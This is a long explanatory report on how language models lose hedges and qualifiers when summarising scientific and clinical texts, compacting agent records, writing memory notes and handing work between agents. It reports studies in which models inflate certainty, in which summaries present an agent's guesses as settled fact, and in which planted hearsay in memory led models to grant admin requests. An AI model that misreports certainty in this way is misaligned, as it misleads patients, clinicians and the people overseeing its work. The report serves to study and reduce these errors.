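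A better summary would be "Weekly dulaglutide controls blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes." It is short and keeps the limits that matter most to a doctor. But under the study's coding it would count as an overgeneralisation, like Llama's version, because it is in the present tense. "Dulaglutide was effective and safe in young people with type 2 diabetes" would probably pass because it is in the past tense, even though it leaves out the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

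## Why do models drop qualifiers, and does telling them not to help?

No single cause explains why models drop qualifiers. Shortening a text accounts for some of the loss, and the habits of news writing account for more. A model's own belief in a claim seems to matter very little. There is good evidence for the popular explanation that training rewards models for sounding confident, but most of it comes from models answering questions rather than rewriting text. Telling a model to preserve uncertainty helps, but in the best result from clinical documents, more than a third of the surviving claims did not keep their original level of certainty.

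### Shortening

A model that has to shorten a text might drop hedges just to save words, because deleting a hedge usually leaves a grammatical sentence with the main claim intact.

Belem and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources. But even after the researchers accounted for length, similarity in meaning and the model used, news rewrites inflated certainty more than paraphrases did. They then looked only at rewrites whose length was within one word of the original. In the news task, several models still made about 45% to 55% of these sound more certain.

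Many of the changes save no words. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once paraphrased "We show" as "Our analysis proves". The test covered single sentences averaging about 29 words. Shortening probably matters more when a model reduces a whole paper to a paragraph.

### Beliefs and writing habits

Belem and colleagues found little relationship between a model's own view of a scientific finding and how the model changed the finding's certainty. They were testing whether a model might drop "may" from a claim because its training data treats the claim as true. They had models give their view of each finding, scored the answers from opposition to support, and compared the scores with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, where 0 means no relationship. It would have been clearly positive if belief drove the changes, because models would have inflated the claims they supported.

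That is decent evidence against belief as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. Noise in either score would pull the correlation towards zero, and the opinion a model states when asked may not match whatever influences its wording.

Familiar wording might affect whether a model keeps a qualifier, even if the model's belief in the claim does not. Scientific findings are general claims, and a model has probably seen many similar sentences in training, often worded more confidently. An X-ray report describes one patient the model knows nothing about. Belem and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why models distorted scientific findings more than radiology reports, but they did not test the idea.

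The instructions also differed. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, while the prompt for paraphrasing single X-ray sentences did not. A model that can't reuse "may be" has to find a substitute, and few phrases have exactly the same strength. That instruction could explain some of the gap between the two fields.

Genre has a clearer effect, since all five models distorted more findings in the news task than in plain paraphrases. Science journalism often favours confident, attention-grabbing language, whereas radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt. A model that learned both styles might apply them regardless of how certain the source was. But genre cannot fully explain the distortion, since the models also distorted findings in plain paraphrases, and their news rewrites changed certainty far more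 often than human journalists' rewrites did.

### Recognising a hedge

Perhaps models drop hedges because they don't understand them. Du and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 hedged or negated claims from their clinical documents, 100 at each of their five levels of certainty. For each claim, the model saw a short extract, quoted the cue and chose its level. It chose the correct level 78.4% of the time. When it ranked claims from most to least certain, it got the full order right for 86% of pairs but only 48% of sets of five.

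Yet when the same model summarised clinical documents under a plain prompt, only 46% of the claims it mentioned kept their original level of certainty. Du and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise hedges but does not prioritise keeping them when shortening and smoothing a text.

The comparison is a little unfair because the recognition test pointed out the claim and defined the levels, while a summariser has to notice each hedge unaided in a document of several hundred words. But the kind of error supports their conclusion. A model that confused "possible" with "probable" would move a claim by one level, yet only 5% of the surviving claims in Gemini's summaries shifted partway towards certainty, while 38% lost their cue entirely. An instruction to preserve hedges also helped, although it did not explain what any hedge meant, so the model must already have been able to keep many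 of the hedges it had dropped.

### Training that rewards confident answers

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. This second stage is called post-training, and one common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they will choose, and the main model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the less hedged response, the main model will learn to hedge less.

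Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias at each stage, first by comparing versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. The base models used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained with RLHF used more boosters. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on examples of good responses still used more hedges than boosters, which suggests the change happened during RLHF.

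They then had an open-source reward model score differently phrased answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with boosters 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. They also checked four collections of human ratings of the kind used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

Boosters such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore mildly disliked hedges such as "I'm not sure" but did not prefer boosters. This matches clinical rewriting, where models mostly delete the uncertainty cue and leave a plain statement.

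The models in that study are now old, but newer reward models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer contained a hedge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews experiments in which reward models gave an otherwise identical response a higher score if it stated a higher confidence. It also cites evidence that people are less likely to spot factual errors in assertive text, so raters may reward confidence without meaning to.

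Some training methods that don't use human preferences also change how often a model expresses doubt, so human raters may not be the only source of the problem. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training a model on its own outputs substantially reduced phrases such as "perhaps" and "I'm not sure" in its working on maths problems. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a standard form of reinforcement learning made models much less likely to write phrases such as "let me reconsider". Models trained with the paper's own method kept these phrases but hedged less than the original model.

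None of these experiments had a model rewrite somebody else's text. One of the four collections of ratings did compare summaries, but the main results combine all four. Belem and colleagues consider it plausible that a model that learned to answer trivia questions without hedging would also leave hedges out of summaries, but they say that existing studies do not establish this. GPT-5.4 is a reason for caution because it was also post-trained, yet it added doubt to scientific findings twice as often as it removed it.

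Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect post-training, and note that ChatGPT-4.5 widened fewer conclusions than most of the other new models they tested. OpenAI had released it only as a "research preview", so they reason that user feedback had shaped it less. This support is weak because it rests on one model and because preview models have usually been through post-training too.

### Does less randomness help?

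Models choose words partly at random, and users who work through a programming interface can often control how random the choice is. At each step the model gives every possible next word a score z, and a setting called temperature (T) converts the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all words j

A low temperature makes likely words even more likely. At temperature 0, the model always picks the word with the highest score (greedy decoding).

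Two studies disagree about whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee estimated that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important summaries. If half of the summaries had a broad conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would at 0. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the additional changes were towards certainty.

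Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Changing "The drug may have reduced pain" to "The drug reduced pain" makes the claim more certain, but no broader under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding. A claim can also become broader but less certain, as when "The drug reduced pain" becomes "The drug may reduce pain". One study used summaries of abstracts, while the other used rewrites of single sentences. Their settings also differed, because Belem and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 1.

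The models may matter too. Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature for only five of their ten models, and Belem and colleagues tested only one of those five, Llama 3.3 70B. In Belem and colleagues' study, greedy decoding worsened Llama's results more than any other model's.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, may also explain why models drop qualifiers. If a model paraphrasing a sentence gives "is" a 55% chance and "may be" a 45% chance, it will write "may be" in 45% of attempts at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. If the chances were reversed, it would always write "may be" at temperature 0, so removing randomness helps only when the most likely wording is faithful.

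A summariser may often be most likely to keep the source's past tense, in which case random variation would do more harm than good. A model that has to reword a hedged sentence may tend to choose the confident version. Together, these tendencies would reconcile the two studies, but neither study tested this explanation.

Setting the temperature to 0 is not enough to preserve hedges. Du and colleagues used this setting for all their clinical texts, and about two in five of the surviving hedged claims still became definite.

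### Asking for accuracy

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what you want, and three studies have tried it with different instructions.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two other prompts. In one, they told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved answers in earlier research. In the other, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a broad conclusion under each prompt. Only 20 of the original abstracts had one.

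| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall. The accuracy prompt made broad conclusions more likely in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised their odds by a factor of 1.9 across the study. The size of this effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). It was also only just significant (p = 0.020), because Peters and Chin-Yee used a stricter threshold than usual, 0.025, to allow for running several analyses.

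They speculate that the prompt backfires in the same way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They have not tested this, and Belem and colleagues' results count against it as a general rule, since adding a similar prohibition, "Do not hallucinate", to their prompts did not backfire.

The accuracy prompt may have backfired partly by changing the models' style. Summaries can also narrow a conclusion by changing it from the present tense to the past. On all 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo widened 47 conclusions after the accuracy prompt, up from 41, but narrowed only 4, down from 8, so the total number of mismatches barely changed (49 to 51). The total for GPT-3.5 Turbo also barely changed (32 to 35). The prompt seems to have pushed these two models towards the present tense without making them much less faithful overall. That does not account for the results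 from DeepSeek, which widened 29 of the medical abstracts after a plain request and 67 after the accuracy prompt.

### Asking for certainty

The accuracy prompt did not mention scope or certainty. Belem and colleagues used more specific instructions, which they added to their science prompts one at a time:

1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

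With all three in place, the share of paraphrases that changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across five models. In news rewrites it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. After the rough correction for the judge's errors described earlier, the drops look somewhat larger, from about 46% to 33% in paraphrases and from about 63% to 35% in news.

The instructions also removed nearly all of the extra distortion from news writing, shrinking the gap between the two tasks from about 14 percentage points to about 2. Models therefore seem able to avoid the distortion that comes with news style when told to, but something else still distorts the plain paraphrases. One possible cause is the paraphrase prompt, which still told models not to copy phrases, even though copying "may be" is the easiest way to preserve it.

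Because the instructions were cumulative, the study does not show how well the third would work alone.

Du and colleagues wrote a "guarded prompt" for clinical documents, in which they told models to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the plain prompt, then the guarded one. The last two columns contain products of the published rates, and cover every qualified claim in the source, including those a model left out.

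| Model | Task | Survivors at original level | All source claims at original level | All source claims made definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clinician summary | 43% → 63% | 24% → 42% | 23% → 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clinician summary | 46% → 63% | 23% → 39% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Clinician summary | 44% → 56% | 24% → 33% | 20% → 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patient rewrite | 34% → 43% | 11% → 16% | 15% → 15% |
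| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Patient rewrite | 39% → 46% | 18% → 22% | 20% → 18% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Patient rewrite | 38% → 48% | 18% → 24% | 21% → 17% |

With the guarded prompt, the share of surviving claims that became definite fell by 7 to 19 percentage points for every model in both tasks. The prompt worked better in summaries for clinicians than in rewrites for patients, where plain language leaves less room for phrases like "cannot exclude". In Claude Haiku 4.5's patient rewrites, a smaller share of the surviving claims became definite, but the model mentioned more claims, so a patient would read about as many overconfident statements as before.

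Claude's guarded summaries for clinicians mentioned 68% of the source's qualified claims, up from 55%. They were probably longer as a result, and some of the gain may have come from less compression rather than more attention to hedges. As with the earlier figures, plain negations make it hard to tell exactly how much more often real hedges survived.

Together, the three experiments suggest that an instruction should name what to preserve. The two instructions that mentioned certainty or hedges helped models keep them, while a general demand for accuracy made most models' conclusions broader. But each experiment measured a different outcome, so they don't show whether the accuracy prompt also removes hedges or whether the guarded prompt also keeps scope qualifiers.

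### Balanced errors are still errors

Belem and colleagues' first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation by similar proportions, so inflation remained more common. Adding the third made the two about equally common, which removed the bias toward inflation, but both still occurred.

Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 30 of them more certain and 15 less certain, so the ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. With a better prompt, it makes 20 more certain and 20 less certain. The ratio is now 1 and the average change may be zero, but 40 sentences still misstate the original's certainty, only five fewer than before.

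Whether that matters depends on how someone uses the text. A researcher who wants a rough impression of a field from hundreds of summaries benefits from the balance, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a patient reads only one report, and if it describes a possible tumour as definite, an opposite error in another patient's report doesn't help.

The two kinds of improvement may also need different methods. A model can fix the balance by writing more cautiously everywhere, but to keep each sentence at its original level of certainty, it has to compare that sentence with its source. Du and colleagues' results only partly show which of these their prompt achieved, because their benchmark can record a hedge added to a negation such as "no pneumonia" but not one added to a definite statement that the patient has a condition.

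### Examples, checks and quotation

Belem and colleagues propose, but have not tested, putting examples of faithful rewrites in the prompt to show a model what "preserve the degree of certainty" means in practice. A sensible set would include definite sentences whose rewrites are also definite, since a model given only hedged examples might start hedging everything.

They also propose checking each draft against its source, which Du and colleagues recommend as well. The procedure would work like this:

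1. The model writes one or more drafts.
2. A second model compares each draft with the source and looks for changes in certainty.
3. The system rejects any draft with a change, and either uses another or asks for a new one.

The judge's error rates from earlier give a rough idea of how much this could achieve. The judge detected about 95% of deliberate changes in certainty and wrongly flagged about 13% of unchanged sentences. If 40 out of 100 drafts changed the certainty of their source, it would reject 38 of them, along with about 8 of the 60 faithful drafts. Of the 54 drafts that passed, 2, or about 4%, would be distorted, and the system would have to replace the other 46.

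Real results would probably be worse, because the deliberate edits were clear changes, while many real ones are so slight that even people disagree about them. A system that keeps generating drafts until one passes will also tend to accept drafts with errors the judge misses. To find out whether the method works, researchers would need to score the accepted drafts with human raters or a different judge, since the original judge has already approved them.

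Quoting the important sentences word for word avoids losing qualifiers through rewording. The Japanese video study offers some indirect support, since the rate of hedging did not change significantly when a system copied the health-related sentences instead of summarising them. But a system can still quote a claim and leave out the caveat two sentences later, and a radiologist's exact words do little for a patient who needs a report in plain language. A compromise would be to explain the finding in plain language and quote only the phrase that expresses the doubt.

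For scope, Peters and Chin-Yee instead suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to each request so that models report research results in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve scores on their own measure but probably do little to change how the public reads the findings.

### Changing the reward

If post-training is part of the cause, changing what it rewards should help. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against hedges and adding more hedged responses to the data. Belem and colleagues suggest training models on faithful rewrites or penalising changes in certainty directly. These are proposals, but researchers have tested related ideas on other tasks.

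One approach is to repair the reward model. *One Bias After Another* identified a direction in the reward models' internal activity that corresponds to hedging, and used it to reduce the bias. Afterwards, the reward models were more accurate when the correct answer was hedged. They also favoured hedging in general, but more strongly when they were uncertain. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a single bias can push the main model towards exploiting another. A penalty for long answers might also discourage hedges, because models often write longer, more qualified responses when they are unsure.

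Another approach is to reward a model for flagging its doubts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on trivia questions and let it add an "uncertain" marker to its answers. The rewards were:

| Answer | Without marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +5 | +3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The two are equal when p = 2 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.57. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by marking only the answers that are less than 57% likely to be right.

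This reward would be wrong for a summariser, because it depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose a paper says that a drug "may" cause headaches, and the model has strong evidence that it does. The model would get a higher reward by dropping "may", which could improve its calibration but would make the summary unfaithful. A summariser's reward would instead have to compare the summary's wording with the source's. The model could then get the maximum reward by copying the source, so the reward would also need to favour brevity or plain language.

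Rewards that tolerate hedging can also produce too much of it, because a model that says "possibly" about everything is rarely wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, guards against this by allowing each caption a number of hedges that grows with its length and penalizing any excess. It multiplies the reward by exp(−0.1 × excess hedges), so one excess hedge cuts the reward by about 10% and five cut it by about 39%.

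An allowance based on length makes some sense for captions, but the right number of hedges in a summary depends on the source. A faithful summary of a very tentative paper could exceed the allowance and be penalized, while a summary of a well-established result could add several needless hedges without penalty.

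## Does the loss grow when text is summarised again and again?

The loss can grow with each rewrite, but it does not always. When models paraphrased their own output five times, sentences about X-rays kept sounding more certain, while scientific findings changed mostly on the first pass. This matters for AI agents, which may summarise their own records many times during a long job. Recent tests show that a single summary can present an agent's guess as fact, and that repeated summaries make agents less reliable. None of those tests tracked individual hedges through a series of summaries.

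### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues had each of their five main models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on for five passes. The judge compared every version with the original sentence, not with the previous version.

With scientific findings, the share that sounded more certain and the share that sounded less certain both jumped on the first pass and then barely changed. With X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain kept rising, and by the fifth pass it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than after the first, going from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share that sounded less certain stayed flat and was below 15% for every model except Llama, so nearly all the additional change was towards certainty.

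Some of the X-ray sentences became more certain one step at a time. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In another chain, the wording about a cloudy patch went from "could represent" early pneumonia to phrases such as "are suggested by" and finally "is evidenced by". Each step in the second chain is fairly small, so a check that compared each version only with the previous one might pass them all.

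Belem and colleagues suggest that X-ray sentences may have kept changing partly because they had more hedges to lose. The X-ray source texts contained 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the experiment counted changes per sentence, and X-ray sentences are shorter. In the reports they came from, the average sentence has about 11 words, compared with 29 for a scientific finding. If the sampled sentences were of typical length, each X-ray sentence had about 0.54 markers and each finding about 0.45, so the difference per sentence would be small.

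The plateau in science also reflects only how many findings changed, not by how much. In all four of the study's single-sentence tasks, the judge's scores shifted further towards certainty after five passes than after one, so some findings that were already worded with more certainty may have become more certain again with later passes.

### A simple model of repeated loss

Suppose that every rewrite has the same chance p of removing the hedge from a hedged claim, and the same chance q of adding a hedge to a claim that has none. Let h(n) be the share of claims that are hedged after n passes. The next pass leaves the hedged claims that kept their hedge, plus the unhedged ones that gained one:

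h(n + 1) = (1 − p) × h(n) + q × (1 − h(n)) = q + (1 − p − q) × h(n)

The share stops changing when losses equal gains, which happens at h* = q ÷ (p + q). Each pass multiplies the remaining distance from h* by (1 − p − q). If every claim starts with a hedge, then:

h(n) = h* + (1 − h*) × (1 − p − q)ⁿ

When q is 0, no hedge ever comes back and all of them eventually disappear. When q is above 0, the loss levels off.

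Applying this to Claude Haiku 4.5's X-ray results means counting a sentence that sounds surer than the original as one that has lost its hedge. If each pass removed 20% of the remaining hedges and none returned, 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% would survive five passes and 67% would be lost. The actual loss was 40%. The table compares that prediction with one in which hedges return at the rate needed to match the result.

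| Pass | Lost if no hedge returns (p = 20%, q = 0) | Lost if some return (p = 20%, q = 28%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 36% |
| 4 | 59% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |
| Long run | 100% | 42% |

The right-hand column would be exactly the same if hedges never returned but only 42% of the sentences could become more certain, each with a 48% chance of doing so on every pass. We therefore can't tell from the totals alone whether hedges come back or whether some sentences are unlikely to become more certain.

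Tracking individual sentences is more informative. Belem and colleagues found that X-ray sentences that had become surer tended to stay that way, which suggests that lost uncertainty did not often return. It also makes sense that many sentences would not become surer, because the researchers had picked half of them for sounding certain, and a model can do little to strengthen a sentence like "The right lung is clear."

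Neither version fits perfectly, though, because both have nearly levelled off by the fifth pass, when the real figure was still rising. Gradual strengthening could explain this, since the judge sometimes treats a small change such as "could" to "may" as a tie. A sentence might therefore strengthen over several passes before the judge counts it as surer.

The judge's false alarms also explain some of the gap. Correcting for them and for the increases the judge misses, at the error rates given earlier, would lower Claude Haiku 4.5's figures to about 13% after one pass and 38% after five. If losses were independent at the corrected rate, they would reach 51% after five passes, so the gap between prediction and result would halve.

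The plateau in science could have more than one explanation. In this model, if p were 40% and q were 50%, the first pass would remove 40% of hedges and the loss would settle at 44%. Individual sentences would keep gaining and losing hedges, but the total would hardly change. The plateau could equally occur because the first pass removes all the hedges that language models tend to remove.

### Longer chains, different measurements

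Two earlier studies used much longer chains but did not measure certainty. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from 20 texts in chains of 50 steps, each step starting from the previous output. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

To describe where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. Applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed point, which they call an attractor. The two-state model has the same form, with h* as its attractor. They found that attractors were stronger when the task gave the model more freedom, and weakest for plain rephrasing. If certainty behaves the same way, a loose request to write something based on a report should move the wording towards the model's attractor faster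 than a request to paraphrase the report.

Their results also show that ranking models by a single pass can mislead. In one task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first pass, but after nine passes Llama's were much less toxic. Similarly, a model that keeps most hedges in one summary might lose many of them over a long chain.

In most experiments in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news story about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs became one about a small car that received compensation after a rock hit it. The researchers measured how closely the wording matched the original and how many facts survived. Accuracy fell much faster through Thai than through French, and it also fell when models rephrased English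 text without translating it.

Strict instructions and a low temperature both slowed the decline. With almost no randomness, Llama 3.1 8B lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. A low temperature may not help preserve hedges, though, because removing randomness increased certainty inflation in the single-pass tests. A chain could drop a hedge in the first pass and then repeat the unhedged claim in every later one.

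### When an agent summarises its own record

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that compaction can happen many times in one session. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. The agent adds each action and its result to the record, and when the record exceeds a set limit, a model compresses all of it, including the previous summary. The new summary is then the only history of those steps available to the agent and to the next compaction.

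*KVMem* (2026) explains why the loss can be permanent. Two different histories can produce the same summary, and nothing in that summary shows which one it came from. If "may have shortened colds" and "shortened colds" are both summarised as "supplement shortens colds", an agent cannot tell which was the original wording without going back to the source. An agent writing a later summary could add "may" only by guessing, and could just as easily add it to the wrong claim.

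Early findings are the most likely to lose their hedges because they go through the most compactions, yet the agent often builds the rest of its work on them. If each compaction removed 10% of the remaining hedges and none returned, a finding from the start of a job with six compactions would have a 53% chance of keeping its hedge (0.9⁶), compared with 90% for one recorded just before the last compaction.

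A lost hedge is also harder to notice than a lost fact. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered eight correctly and said that the information for the other 12 was gone. But if an agent were asked whether the supplement works, it would find a clear answer in "supplement shortens colds" and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

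### What one compaction does to doubt

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents work from a summary. They chose 200 research, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway and had one of 12 models summarise the run's record in about a tenth of its length. The same agent then had to finish the task from the summary, using no more actions than the original run had needed.

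The agent completed 68.5% of the tasks with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, and 56.7% on average across all 12. More than nine in ten failures came from the agent reaching the tight limit on actions.

The timing of compaction had opposite effects on web research and coding. In web research, the average success rate was 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 35% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding, it was 64% at the earlier point and 86% at the later one. A coding agent's changes stay in its files whatever happens to the record, but a research agent's findings, and usually any uncertainty about them, exist only in the record.

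The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the summaries for "premature commitment", which means presenting an unresolved hypothesis as settled without new evidence. It found this error in 57% of the runs that failed before using up their actions and in 46% of those that ran out. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how common the error is overall. The effect on behaviour looks modest, since agents whose summaries had the error were only about 5 percentage points more likely than other failing agents to act on an unverified claim.

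One of the research tasks shows how the error can end a search. The agent had to identify a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s from a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the compaction, it had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which matched the description of the merger but has a Hebrew name. One summary listed the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted a wrong answer two actions later. Other summaries mentioned the problem with the name, and the agents that received them searched for longer, but most eventually chose another school that did not fit either. Only two of the 12 summaries led to the right answer, and both had kept other possibilities open.

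All 12 summaries also treated the school's location in a gold-rush town as one of the task's clues, though the question had not mentioned a gold rush. The agent had guessed this detail while searching.

Adding doubt can also do harm. In another task, the agent had rejected a medical article because it had eight authors instead of the required seven. All 12 summaries recorded the mismatch, but eight described the article as still worth checking. With five of those eight, the agent used all 39 of its remaining actions without success. The other four summaries all led to the right answer. A check that only counted surviving facts would have scored all 12 about equally.

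Agents often act on entries in their summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. After compaction, an agent cannot tell which entries record something that happened and which the summarising model inferred.

### What many compactions do

*CompAct-Bench* used only one compaction per run. Min and colleagues tested repeated compaction on 147 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates. As they reduced the space for the record, the agent's success rate fell, and it more often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. Tasks that needed more steps were affected most. This is consistent with damage accumulating over repeated compactions, but long tasks may also be more sensitive to any one bad summary.

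Deleting the oldest entries worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, except when space was tightest. In that case, agents succeeded 73% of the time with summarising and 42% with deletion. AppWorld favours deletion because an agent can look up most forgotten information again, but it can't recover its own earlier doubts this way.

The researchers also measured how much recent events influenced the agent's next action. They scored how far its choices differed from those it made with the full history, where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.149 when the agent had an old summary plus the recent events word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered those events, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. Compared with keeping the events word for word, summarising them raised the score by about 60% as much as leaving them out. If a late discovery that casts doubt on an earlier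 finding is summarised, the agent might therefore give it too little weight. The researchers did not test this directly or measure expressed certainty.

### Long-term memory

Some agents also keep notes between conversations. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested directly whether qualifiers survive in these notes by planting ten remarks in conversations, such as a user mentioning that Alice had been promoted to admin. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned all ten into unqualified statements of fact. A simple store that saved the conversation word for word changed none of them.

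The test was small and artificial, and the remarks were hedged mainly by being hearsay. But the wording affected what agents did. When Kwon told five models that Alice's clearance "is admin", which was false, all five granted 81% of the requests made in her name. When the note called her "probably an admin", they granted between 0% and 40%. A confident note can also become false over time, without any planted remark. Both products corrected their notes when a later message in the conversation said that Alice had lost the role, but if she lost it without the conversation mentioning it, the confident note stayed.

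A model's memory notes can also omit limits on when a claim holds. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the models changed "is working" to "works" in their notes, losing the hint that the job might be temporary, while leaving "works" alone. They never did the reverse. In the two-state model, q for this qualifier was about zero, so further rewriting could only add to the loss. The consequences are less clear. One model acted without checking on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes, but others showed no difference and one showed the opposite.

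Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied whether notes preserve who made a claim. They tested seven ways of writing memory with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, claims appeared in some notes with more authority than their source justified. For example, a third party's report about a user could become a fact about the user. The error was absent from the remaining combination only because no claims were stored.

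When the researchers required the models to store each claim, 55.8% of the claims gained unjustified authority. When they also told the models to preserve who made each claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many claims as before. Such an instruction probably helps more when a model is writing the first note from the original conversation, because a model rewriting that note later can preserve only what the note still contains.

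## What happens to doubt when one agent hands work to another?

An agent's doubt can disappear in a handoff even when nobody deletes or rewords a hedge. In the earlier example, the subagent names the trial it chose but not how close the choice was. Search queries, tool calls and data fields can also leave out how close a choice was. This reasoning is hard to dispute, but the evidence on how much harm the problem does is more limited, because it comes mostly from small models and no AI company appears to have published figures on how often subagents' caveats reach the final report.

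### The same choice at 51% and at 95%

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example sells two cold supplements with similar names, A and B. A subagent has to work out which one the 60 nurses took and enter its code in a form. If the paper describes the product clearly, the subagent might be 95% confident that the nurses took A. If the description is vague, it might be 51% confident in A and 49% in B. It enters "A" either way. Because the subagent never wrote a hedge, comparing the hedges before and after the handoff would not reveal the lost doubt.

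The orchestrator should respond differently in the two cases. Assume the subagent is well calibrated, a wrong code costs the chain $100, and a check costs $10 and always finds the right product.

| Subagent's confidence in A | Expected cost of accepting "A" | Cost of checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 × $100 = $5 | $10 | Accept |
| 51% | 0.49 × $100 = $49 | $10 | Check |

An orchestrator that sees only "A" has to treat every handoff alike. Suppose the subagent is 95% confident in nine out of ten handoffs and 51% confident in the rest. Accepting them all costs $9.40 per handoff on average (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $49) and checking them all costs $10, so accepting them all is better, even though the 51% handoffs cause more than half of the cost. If the orchestrator knew the subagent's confidence, it could check only the 51% handoffs and pay $5.50 on average (0.9 × $5 + 0.1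 × $10).

Shi and colleagues make the same point mathematically. They describe the sender's state as a set of probabilities, one for each option, and the handoff as a function that returns only the most probable option. Many different sets of probabilities have the same top option, so nobody can recover the original probabilities from that option alone. In their example, an agent choosing among three search queries sends the search engine the same query whether it gives its favourite 95% or gives the three queries 36%, 34% and 30%.

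They suggest entropy as a rough measure of what disappears:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy of the subagent's choice between A and B is about 0.29 bits at 95% confidence and almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two options, at 51%. After the handoff it is 0 in both cases because only one option is left. The format therefore removes the most information when the choice was closest, which is also when the receiver has the most reason to check.

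### Confidence laundering

A receiving agent may mistake an uncertain decision for a sound one because it arrives correctly formatted. Shi and colleagues call this "confidence laundering". A complete tool call looks ready to run and a filled-in field looks validated, even when the content is close to a guess.
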